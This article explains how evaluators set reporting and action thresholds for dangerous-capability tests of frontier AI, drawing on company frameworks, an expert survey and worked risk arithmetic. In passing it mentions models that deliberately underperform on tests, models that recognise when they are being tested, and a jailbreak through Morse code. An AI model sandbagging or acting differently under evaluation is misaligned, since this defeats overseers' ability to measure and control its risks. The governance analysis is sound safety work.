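# Setting reporting thresholds in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems

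## What is a reporting threshold?

A reporting threshold is the test result at which an evaluator of an AI model must report it to someone, whether or not any other action follows. Companies, government institutes and independent groups test the most capable models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as building biological weapons, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. These tests produce many results, most of which need no attention, so someone has to decide which ones do.

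Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on questions about why laboratory experiments fail. The model answers 62 per cent correctly, compared with 40 per cent for its predecessor and an average of 65 per cent for working biologists. The developer plans to release it in three weeks. The score does not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The evaluator can file the result, or report it to the developer's leadership or a government. If nobody has decided beforehand which results should be reported and to whom, the choice will probably depend on who is involved and how close the release date is. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues on similar grounds for setting thresholds in advance to avoid ad hoc decisions.

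The test in this example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. It depends on a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI would contribute. The 62 per cent can't be interpreted without a threat model, because skill at explaining failed experiments matters only if failed experiments are part of what stops an attacker. Developers therefore usually work out the threat scenarios with specialists first and then build the tests from them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

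Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it refused the questions or deliberately did badly on them. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with the model, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. The 62 per cent figure does not measure uplift, because no person took part. Measuring uplift requires a study comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

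### Compute, risk and capability

A threshold needs a quantity to draw a line through, and developers and regulators have used three.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, and developers know it before running any tests. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set one of 10²⁶, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). But compute is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers build a risky model with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses small capable models. It also flags large harmless ones for evaluation. The problem is growing because a rising share of progress comes from techniques that developers apply after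 initial training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed that nobody should use compute alone to judge a risk unacceptable (1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to pick out models for closer study (0.68), which people from private companies leaned slightly against (−0.17) and everyone else leaned towards (0.79).

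A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, which are what people ultimately care about. Other industries use such thresholds. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have decades of flight data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI evaluators lack a comparable record and understanding of failures. Respondents to the survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking (mean 1.23), and they split evenly (mean 0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. For now, risk thresholds are more useful for deriving capability thresholds than for testing models directly.

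A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that some action must follow. Company safety policies mostly use this kind of threshold. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold called CB-1 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. An evaluator can test for an ability like this, but cannot test for a probability of catastrophe. A capability threshold does not account for who will have access to the model, what safeguards surround it, or whether anyone who wants to do harm would use it.

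It is also vague, because "significantly help" does not specify a score with which the evaluator could compare the 62 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined an earlier version of Anthropic's policy and found a quantitative definition for only one of its capability thresholds, the one for automated AI research, and no account of how the company would measure it. Authors also use the word "threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues count the safeguards adequate to a capability as part of the threshold, and reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the capability as the threshold and the safeguards as the response to it.

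None of the three quantities is best for every purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises policymakers to start from the outcome they want and choose a measure that suits it. Compute works tolerably well for deciding which models to test, but it is nearly useless for deciding whom to tell about a test result.

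### Reporting and acting

A reporting threshold is the point at which the evaluator must tell someone, who may then investigate and take no further action. Much of the confusion about thresholds comes from mixing this up with an action threshold, at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict release or halt.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that technical staff should have to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause, with "a significant buffer" between the two, and should report very conservatively while the science of testing is immature. The paper considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches humans in all areas, but the reasoning applies to other projects too. The buffer is needed because capabilities can appear suddenly, and whoever receives the report needs time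 to check it and prepare a response. Some dangers, such as theft of the model or misuse by insiders, also arise during training or internal use, before any decision about release. How wide the buffer should be is a harder question, which depends on error rates and the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a reporting threshold called an "alert threshold", which the company sets below each critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

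Experts also seem to agree more readily on notification than on pausing. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured notifying the board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Support for pausing was lower (0.83), even on the condition that the company had no adequate safeguards to apply. There was less support still for using capability thresholds to decide pauses in development at all (0.50), and opinion on this was the second most divided in the survey. Respondents supported adding safeguards at least as strongly as any notification (1.23), so their reluctance is specific to pausing. These results need some caution because the questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and respondents from private companies supported notifying a public body much less (0.50) than the rest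 did (1.33).

Companies began with action thresholds, and reporting played a minor part. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. Four days later, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", to monitor how close their models came, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By the end of 2025, a dozen companies had such frameworks, nearly all built on "if-then" commitments,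 under which a company applies a given safeguard if a model reaches a given capability. Since then, the balance has shifted slightly toward reporting. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to meet its full set of safety standards regardless of what competitors do, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the same revision, it began to require public Risk Reports on its models.

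### Who receives the report

The phrase "someone must be told" does not specify who. Recipients differ in what they can do, so a single test may need several reporting thresholds, one for each recipient.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own decision makers | Order further tests, add safeguards, delay or cancel a release | They also want the release to go ahead |
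| An outside evaluator's client (a developer or a government) | Challenge the finding, pay for a deeper test, pass the result on | The finding may go no further than the client |
| A government body | Run its own tests, alert security agencies, write or enforce rules | It needs expertise, secure systems and legal authority |
| The public, including outside researchers | Examine the developer's reasoning, compare companies, press for change | It sees an edited version and cannot test an unreleased model |

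Speed matters most when reporting within the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports to the board, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, with an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC. US agencies have used CRITIC since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

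*The Closing Window* (2026) supports reporting to governments because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing that it existed. It argues that governments should have the information before such a model exists and before AI systems can automate AI research. Kolt and colleagues would send cybersecurity findings to one agency and biological findings to another. They would also send reports to other developers, which the table leaves out, so that those developers could adjust their own safety policies. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them, and commercially sensitive details of how a model was trained would go only to government.

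In practice, companies can notify the government much later. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Under that wording, the company would notify the government only after the model has passed the action threshold, and only if safeguards have not dealt with the danger. For reports to the government, this reverses the order that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Legal reporting duties may require more than a company volunteers.

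The public hears last, partly for good reason. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information from the public if it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, though they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. Methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model are an obvious thing to withhold.

### The two errors

An evaluator can fail to report a dangerous model, which is a missed danger, or report one that is not dangerous, which is a false alarm. The model in the example would not be reported with a threshold at 65 per cent, but would be with one at 50 per cent. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely, and only a better test reduces both. A participant in the public consultation that accompanied the experts' survey described the same trade-off for compute thresholds, saying that one set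 too low subjects too many models to scrutiny and one set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

Missed dangers and false alarms harm different people. A missed danger mostly harms those outside the company, namely the victims of an attack and governments that have lost time to prepare. A false alarm leaves the developer with a delay, some unnecessary safeguards and perhaps bad publicity, and its customers with a later or more restricted product. It also takes up officials' attention, and after enough false alarms they may stop reading the reports. Bengio and colleagues call governments' version of the problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

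When a company sets its own threshold, it suffers most of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed danger. The threshold can therefore drift upwards even if everyone acts in good faith. Of the 98 statements in the survey, experts gave the second-strongest support to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The proposal that companies alone should set them was the least popular (−1.43).

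Missed dangers are also hard to notice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A score below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety. Several developers accepted this in 2025, when they released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some of those decisions may have been false alarms, but the companies judged a false alarm less serious than missing a real danger.

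A mistaken report to a developer's safety board takes a few people's time, while a mistaken halt can delay work by months, so a reporting threshold can allow many more false alarms than an action threshold. This is a good reason for the evaluator with the 62 per cent result to tell the developer's decision makers now. Whether to tell a government too depends on how much the skill would help an attacker, which can't be determined from a test score alone.

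## How is a capability threshold derived from a threat model?

An evaluator can't interpret a score of 62 per cent on a laboratory test without working out who might attack, what stops them now, and how much of that obstacle the model would remove. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure. The evaluator identifies the decision that the test will serve, describes the threat, picks out the capabilities that matter most to the attacker, and sets the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. In the paper's running example, from cybersecurity, a decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

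### From a decision to a threshold

The decision comes first because it limits every later step. If a score alone will determine the decision, the test has to be more complete than if experts will interpret the results alongside other evidence. In the example, experts analyse the results before deciding, and the decision concerns only the coming year and a single jurisdiction. These limits save work, since a state with no nuclear plants does not need a scenario about attacking one.

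Gekker and colleagues then distinguish a threat model from a risk scenario, which is a specific instance of it with the type of target, the time frame and other details filled in. One of their threat models is that AI could give security experts abilities that previously only states had. In a matching scenario, a resentful expert uses that help to attack a nuclear reactor. In the running example, they restrict the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work at an infrastructure site. This makes the rest of the derivation manageable but leaves untested whether the model helps outsiders break in. They accept that evaluators can rarely list every threat model in advance, and recommend revising the list while working on the tests.

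The third step is to find the capabilities that would make a critical difference to this attacker. A capability usually qualifies because it removes a bottleneck, covers the hardest part of the work, or lets the attacker operate on a much larger scale. An insider can already program, knows the site and has access to its network, so tests of coding, basic site knowledge or research on the target from outside would reveal little. The insider probably lacks the skill to move from one machine to more important systems on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose this skill, called lateral movement, to test. If the attacker were an outsider, research on the target might be worth testing too.

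The last step is to set the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Code that basic security products would stop before it did harm is unlikely to matter on a monitored network, so one possible threshold is lateral movement that standard products would probably miss. In the example, the threshold is a system whose code can move through the network and cause damage, such as wiping a server, 10 per cent of the time. Evaluators can test this against the security products that infrastructure sites in that state must have, including those due for installation in the next year. Because the threshold depends on particular defences, it goes out of date when they change.

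Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for any capability threshold:

- **It should be reasonably easy to measure.** A threshold of "high-school level" is usable only if at least an expert can tell what that level is. Some obvious measures mislead. The time that the first human team took to solve a hacking challenge often indicates its difficulty, but some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try a great many keys.
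- **It should be closely tied to the threat.** There should be a reason to think that a model at this level makes the harm more likely. Several evaluators have used challenges from CSAW, a well-known hacking competition, but some of these test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze.
- **It should be easy to resolve.** Experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. They can argue about where it belongs while designing the test, when disagreement does much less damage than it would at the final assessment.

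The 10 per cent threshold does well on the first and last of these, since evaluators can run the code many times and count the successes. Its connection to the threat is weaker, because Gekker and colleagues offer the figure as a working assumption without deriving it. The right figure depends on how often the insider can try. An insider who will be caught after one failure might want much better odds than 10 per cent, while one who can try 100 times without detection, with a 1 per cent chance each time, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The right figure also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept, which the four steps do not specify.

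### Working back from an acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting with an acceptable level of risk. Other industries state this level in numbers. The US limit for catastrophic failures in aviation is 1 in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a limit might cap how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

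After setting a risk limit, the developer or regulator builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. They use it to work out roughly which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and these become the capability thresholds. They also use it to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. Most industries compare a risk estimate with the limit directly, but US nuclear regulators use risk limits in this indirect way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

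As an invented example, suppose that people make 200 attempts a year to cause a certain kind of catastrophe, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.002 expected events a year, or one every 500 years. Suppose also that a regulator sets the limit at 0.004, or one every 250 years. If the number of attempts stays the same, the model may at most double the chance of success per attempt.

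But a model that makes an attack look feasible may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rise to 300, the limit allows each one a chance of 0.004 ÷ 300, or 1 in 75,000. That is only a third higher than before. In general:

*permitted increase (as a multiple) = limit ÷ (attempts with the model available × chance per attempt without it)*

To turn this limit on risk into a capability threshold, suppose that the main bottleneck is working out why a procedure has failed, and that 5 per cent of novices get past it unaided. If the model affects nothing else, doubling the overall chance means raising that 5 per cent to 10 per cent, so the capability threshold is the ability to get one novice in ten past the bottleneck. With 300 attempts, the threshold is one in fifteen. Real attacks have several steps, and a model may help with more than one of them, which complicates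 the calculation.

The same calculation can measure the effect of safeguards. Suppose there are 200 attempts and safeguards prevent nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help. The 180 attackers without help account for 0.0018 expected events, which leaves 0.0022 for the other 20. The model could make those 20 attackers 11 times as likely to succeed before the total reached the limit. Safeguards may therefore make an otherwise unacceptable capability acceptable, provided they work nine times in ten.

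### The inputs nobody knows well

The answer changes a great deal when the inputs change, even with the limit fixed at 0.004.

| Attempts a year with the model available | Chance per attempt without the model | How far the model may raise that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | It may double |
| 300 | 1 in 100,000 | It may rise by a third |
| 400 | 1 in 100,000 | Not at all |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | Not at all |
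| 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | It may rise twentyfold |

The chance of success per attempt is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because such catastrophes are so rare. If there were 200 attempts a year for fifty years and none succeeded, the record would contain 10,000 failures. By the usual statistical rule, that would exclude only chances above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the figure in the example, so the record would be compatible with every row of the table. The real record is even less informative, because people who give up on an attack seldom tell anyone, so nobody has a reliable count of attempts. The number of additional people who would try once a capable model was available is also a guess, because it depends on what people who have not yet acted would do.

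Connecting the test to the bottleneck is also hard. The 62 per cent result does not show how many novices would succeed with the model's explanations. A study that measured this would need about 3,100 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise as small as one in twenty to one in fifteen.

The limit is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs involved in setting it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The example makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every event is equally bad. If the model made a successful attack twice as deadly, a limit on expected deaths would allow no increase in the chance of success. The second is that only one model adds to the risk. If several companies released similar models, each model could stay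 within the limit when assessed separately while their combined risk exceeded it.

### Why decide on capability anyway?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, so risk estimates may inform the decision but should not determine it until the estimates become more reliable.

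One of their reasons is that a company has a motive to produce low risk estimates if it may release a model whenever the estimate is below a limit. In the table, an analyst who lowered the assumed chance per attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would increase the permitted rise from double to twentyfold, and no record could refute the lower figure. Test scores leave less room for this kind of adjustment.

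I think a capability threshold derived from a bad risk estimate must also be bad, so deriving it this way only moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage, but that stage is a better place for it.

Setting a capability threshold in advance lets specialists criticise the assumptions behind it before any release depends on them, and makes the threshold harder to relax once a model is ready. Koessler and colleagues intend the risk estimate to be only one of several considerations in setting the threshold.

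They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, because the question is how much risk society will accept. The survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which experts firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone, supports this view. Schuett worked on both sources, so they are not fully independent. In practice, companies still write the thresholds in their own frameworks. At OpenAI, for example, an internal group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models.

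### How three companies word their thresholds

A usable threshold should specify who the attacker is, what help counts, and what that help is compared with. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026), and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI's wording may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold.

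| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | None named | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating them, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws | "Existing bottlenecks" |
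| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None named | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta, chemical and biological, "high" | Small groups with low or moderate skill, and well-resourced experts for the worst weapons | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
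| Meta, cyber, "high" | No skill level named | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as a major breach at much lower cost or in much less time | What is feasible without frontier AI |

In biology, OpenAI describes the attacker by skill and Google DeepMind by resources. An attacker can have one without the other, like a biology graduate with no money or a rich sect with no scientists. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, and models that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model that helped experts make known weapons but did little for novices would therefore cross neither of OpenAI's thresholds as worded. It could cross Meta's, because one of Meta's scenarios is a skilled and well-resourced group producing a known high-impact agent.

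In cybersecurity, the companies mostly describe what the model can do and leave the attacker out. This makes testing simpler, because the evaluator can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for instance, includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold. It described the ability as working across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" and did not mention severity levels. A public summary can be looser than the rule, but a model might meet one of these descriptions and not the other.

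None of the three companies gives a limit on the probability of harm, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with the companies' own figures. OpenAI comes closest to quantifying severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All three describe the amount of help a model provides with words such as "meaningful", "sufficient" and "substantially". A model that could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario reaches Meta's top threshold only if Meta also concludes that it cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, so that threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

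Google DeepMind now defines its threshold more in terms of risk. Its earlier threshold, reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), applied to a model that would "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with protocols. The current threshold is instead based on uplift in "reference scenarios" that adds expected harm. This is closer to what people care about but harder to measure, and the framework does not describe the scenarios. The framework also adds a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external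 accountability.

Meta comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. For two of its three cyber outcomes, it starts with simple hacking challenges that each have a single target and minimal defences. The model gets ten independent attempts at each challenge, and Meta counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. Meta gives an example cut-off of 75 per cent. A model that scores below this in every category of challenge stays at "moderate or lower" risk. Otherwise, the model is provisionally "high" risk, and Meta will not deploy it in that setting until it has completed harder tests. One result that would confirm the rating is breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarms.

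Allowing ten attempts makes the cut-off stricter than it looks. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model that solved each on only 13 per cent of single attempts would reach 75 per cent. It is easy to tell whether a model has reached Meta's cut-off, but Meta does not explain how it chose the figure, just as Gekker and colleagues do not explain their 10 per cent. An error matters less here because a high score leads to more testing rather than a final verdict, though a low score matters more because it ends the inquiry.

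### Fixed and moving baselines

All three companies try to keep earlier AI models out of the baseline, because otherwise a series of models could each add a little danger and never cross a threshold while the total danger kept growing. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices get past a bottleneck with the tools of 2021, 9 per cent with last year's best model and 10 per cent with a new one. The new model doubles the success rate compared with 2021 but adds only one percentage point compared with last year's model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem a "shifting goalpost". Amazon's threshold, as the Forum recorded it in May 2025, could have this problem because it compares a model with other publicly available research or tools.

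A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because every new model will eventually exceed it, including models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. The Forum considers a fixed year useful but thinks it may be too inflexible in the long term, and leaves the choice open. A fixed baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total, which a government needs to know to plan its defences, while a moving baseline measures how much a particular release would add.

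Developers may also consider other companies' models again when choosing safeguards. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms the competitor's release, publicly acknowledges the change, finds that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A model can therefore cross a threshold with a fixed baseline and still receive weaker safeguards because of what other companies have released.

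Thresholds for automated AI research need a different baseline, because there may be no attacker. The concern is that AI will advance faster than people can test and control it. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a sustained fivefold speed-up over the 2024 rate of progress. Google DeepMind's two corresponding thresholds are a substantial acceleration over historical rates of progress and the full automation, at about the same cost, of any Google team that works on improving AI. A company can check such thresholds against its own records, but with some of them, such as the fivefold speed-up, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, it can confirm the change only after it has happened.

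### Agreement on novices and biological weapons

Despite these differences, the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all contain slight variations on one threshold, according to a May 2025 comparison by the Frontier Model Forum. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The help could be specialist knowledge, step-by-step instruction or troubleshooting, so the laboratory test with the 62 per cent score covers part of it.

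The agreement reflects a shared threat model. If a lack of expertise stops most would-be attackers, a model that supplies it could greatly increase the number of people able to succeed. The companies agree less about experts. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also have thresholds for help to highly skilled people, but the Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift to low-skilled people. The companies also had not agreed on how much uplift is "significant", so two of them could get the same test results for the same model and reach different conclusions.

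The Forum suggests testing a model at several bottlenecks to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. These include generating or assessing ideas at an expert level, acquiring materials and equipment, troubleshooting protocols, releasing or deploying a weapon, and carrying out biological research autonomously. The Forum advises against relying on any single result, although nobody has established which combination of results would be enough. Even a model that gives excellent advice cannot supply a laboratory or dangerous materials, so the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

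## How far below the danger point should the reporting threshold sit?

A reporting threshold sits below the action threshold by a safety buffer, which gives the recipient time to check the result and prepare a response. A buffer that is too narrow gives no useful warning, while one that is too wide produces reports on models that are far from dangerous.

### Why today's score is not enough

Models improve between tests. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first release outside the company, but reassesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Even the first assessment may rely on tests of an earlier version. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company ran its full set of biological and chemical tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then concluded from general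 capability tests and some limited extra testing that the final version had not changed materially. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating every test, but it means that the released version did not undergo the full set.

Scores also vary by chance. A model that answers 77 of 100 questions correctly could easily get 73 or 81 on another 100 of the same difficulty.

A model's ability can rise again after release as users find better prompts, connect it to tools or train it further. An evaluator with three weeks can't try everything that thousands of users will try in a year. Releasing a model in stages may reveal some of these gains earlier. Google, for example, gave its Gemini 4 Argon model first to a select group of cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). What skilled early users can do with a model is useful evidence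 of what others will be able to do with it later.

### When is a report worth its cost?

Suppose that a needless report costs F, a missed danger costs M, and the evaluator thinks that the model is dangerous with probability p. Reporting wastes F if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

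*report if p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If M is nineteen times F, the evaluator should report whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5 per cent. If the evaluator reported twenty models at exactly 5 per cent, on average nineteen reports would be needless, for a total loss of 19F, and one would avoid a loss of M, which is also 19F.

The rule depends only on the ratio of M to F, so using it doesn't require putting a price on a catastrophe. Whoever sets the ratio has to say how many needless reports they would accept to avoid one missed danger.

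The threshold depends on whose losses count, because a missed danger mostly harms people outside the company. Suppose M is nineteen times F for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only a quarter of M. If the developer counts only its own losses, M is 4.75 times F and the threshold rises from 5 to 17 per cent. A developer could reach that figure honestly. It would be better for the developer to estimate F, which it knows best, and for a government or another body that answers to the possible victims to set M. They should settle both before the test.

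The rule also shows how much more evidence a halt needs than a report. If a needless halt is ten times as bad as a needless report and M stays the same, a halt is justified only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 34 per cent (10 ÷ 29). A model with a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous should then be reported but not halted.

### Adding up the buffer

The rule gives a probability, but the evaluator has a score. Take the laboratory test on which the unreleased model scored 62 per cent, and suppose that specialists have placed the action threshold at 80. Suppose also that models gain 4 points a month on this test, that the next test is three months away, and that users will add 5 points through better elicitation after release. A further 3 points allow for measurement error. The buffer is then:

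*(4 points × 3 months) + 3 + 5 = 20 points*

The reporting threshold is therefore 60, and the evaluator should report the model even though it is 18 points short of the action threshold.

The 3 points for measurement error can come from the reporting rule. A model that scores 60 now should reach 77 by the next test, with 12 points added for progress and 5 for elicitation. On a test of about 500 questions, a model with a measured score of 77 has roughly a 5 per cent chance of a true score of 80 or more. On a test of 100 questions, keeping that chance at 5 per cent would require an allowance of about 7 points, which would increase the buffer to 24.

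This calculation treats progress and later elicitation as known, but both are uncertain. If the errors in the estimates of progress and elicitation have standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, keeping the risk at 5 per cent would require a buffer of about 26 points. The calculation also leaves out the time the developer needs to respond. If safeguards take two months to build after the next test, the buffer needs another 8 points.

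Testing more often is the cheapest way to narrow the buffer between the reporting threshold and the danger point. With monthly tests, the original buffer falls from 20 points to 12, so there are fewer needless reports with no loss of protection.

A model can also jump over the buffer. The unreleased model's predecessor scored 40, so the score rose 22 points in one generation. If the predecessor had scored 59, just below the reporting threshold, the same rise would have taken the new model to 81 without any earlier warning. Developers that test only finished models run this risk, which is a good reason to test partly trained versions too. Tests of precursory capabilities, the simpler skills that a more dangerous one requires, can give even earlier warning.

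### Buffers measured in compute

Developers first stated their buffers in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, training data and improvements in algorithms. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass while still at least one such step away from a critical capability level.

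That buffer was only as wide as the interval between tests. A model that narrowly missed the alert at one test could reach the critical level by the next. Anthropic left more room in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer but tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute. At the next test, a model that had narrowly missed the alert would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to become dangerous, so training could continue while the tests ran.

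A developer can guarantee such a buffer only if it can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the effective compute. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not make such predictions confidently, and it has since dropped the sixfold figure. Other developers face the same problem because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood. The direct way to check a prediction about a larger model is to train that model, which is what the buffer is supposed to guard against.

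If no single measure of distance is reliable, a developer can use several. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposal for a government-run project sets reporting levels well below pause levels. It asks technical staff to report at regular dates (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. For the compute trigger, the proposal cites the intervals in existing company practice, which were a twofold increase in effective compute for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. Reporting at regular dates catches progress that needs no extra compute, and the list catches a sudden jump if someone is testing for that capability.

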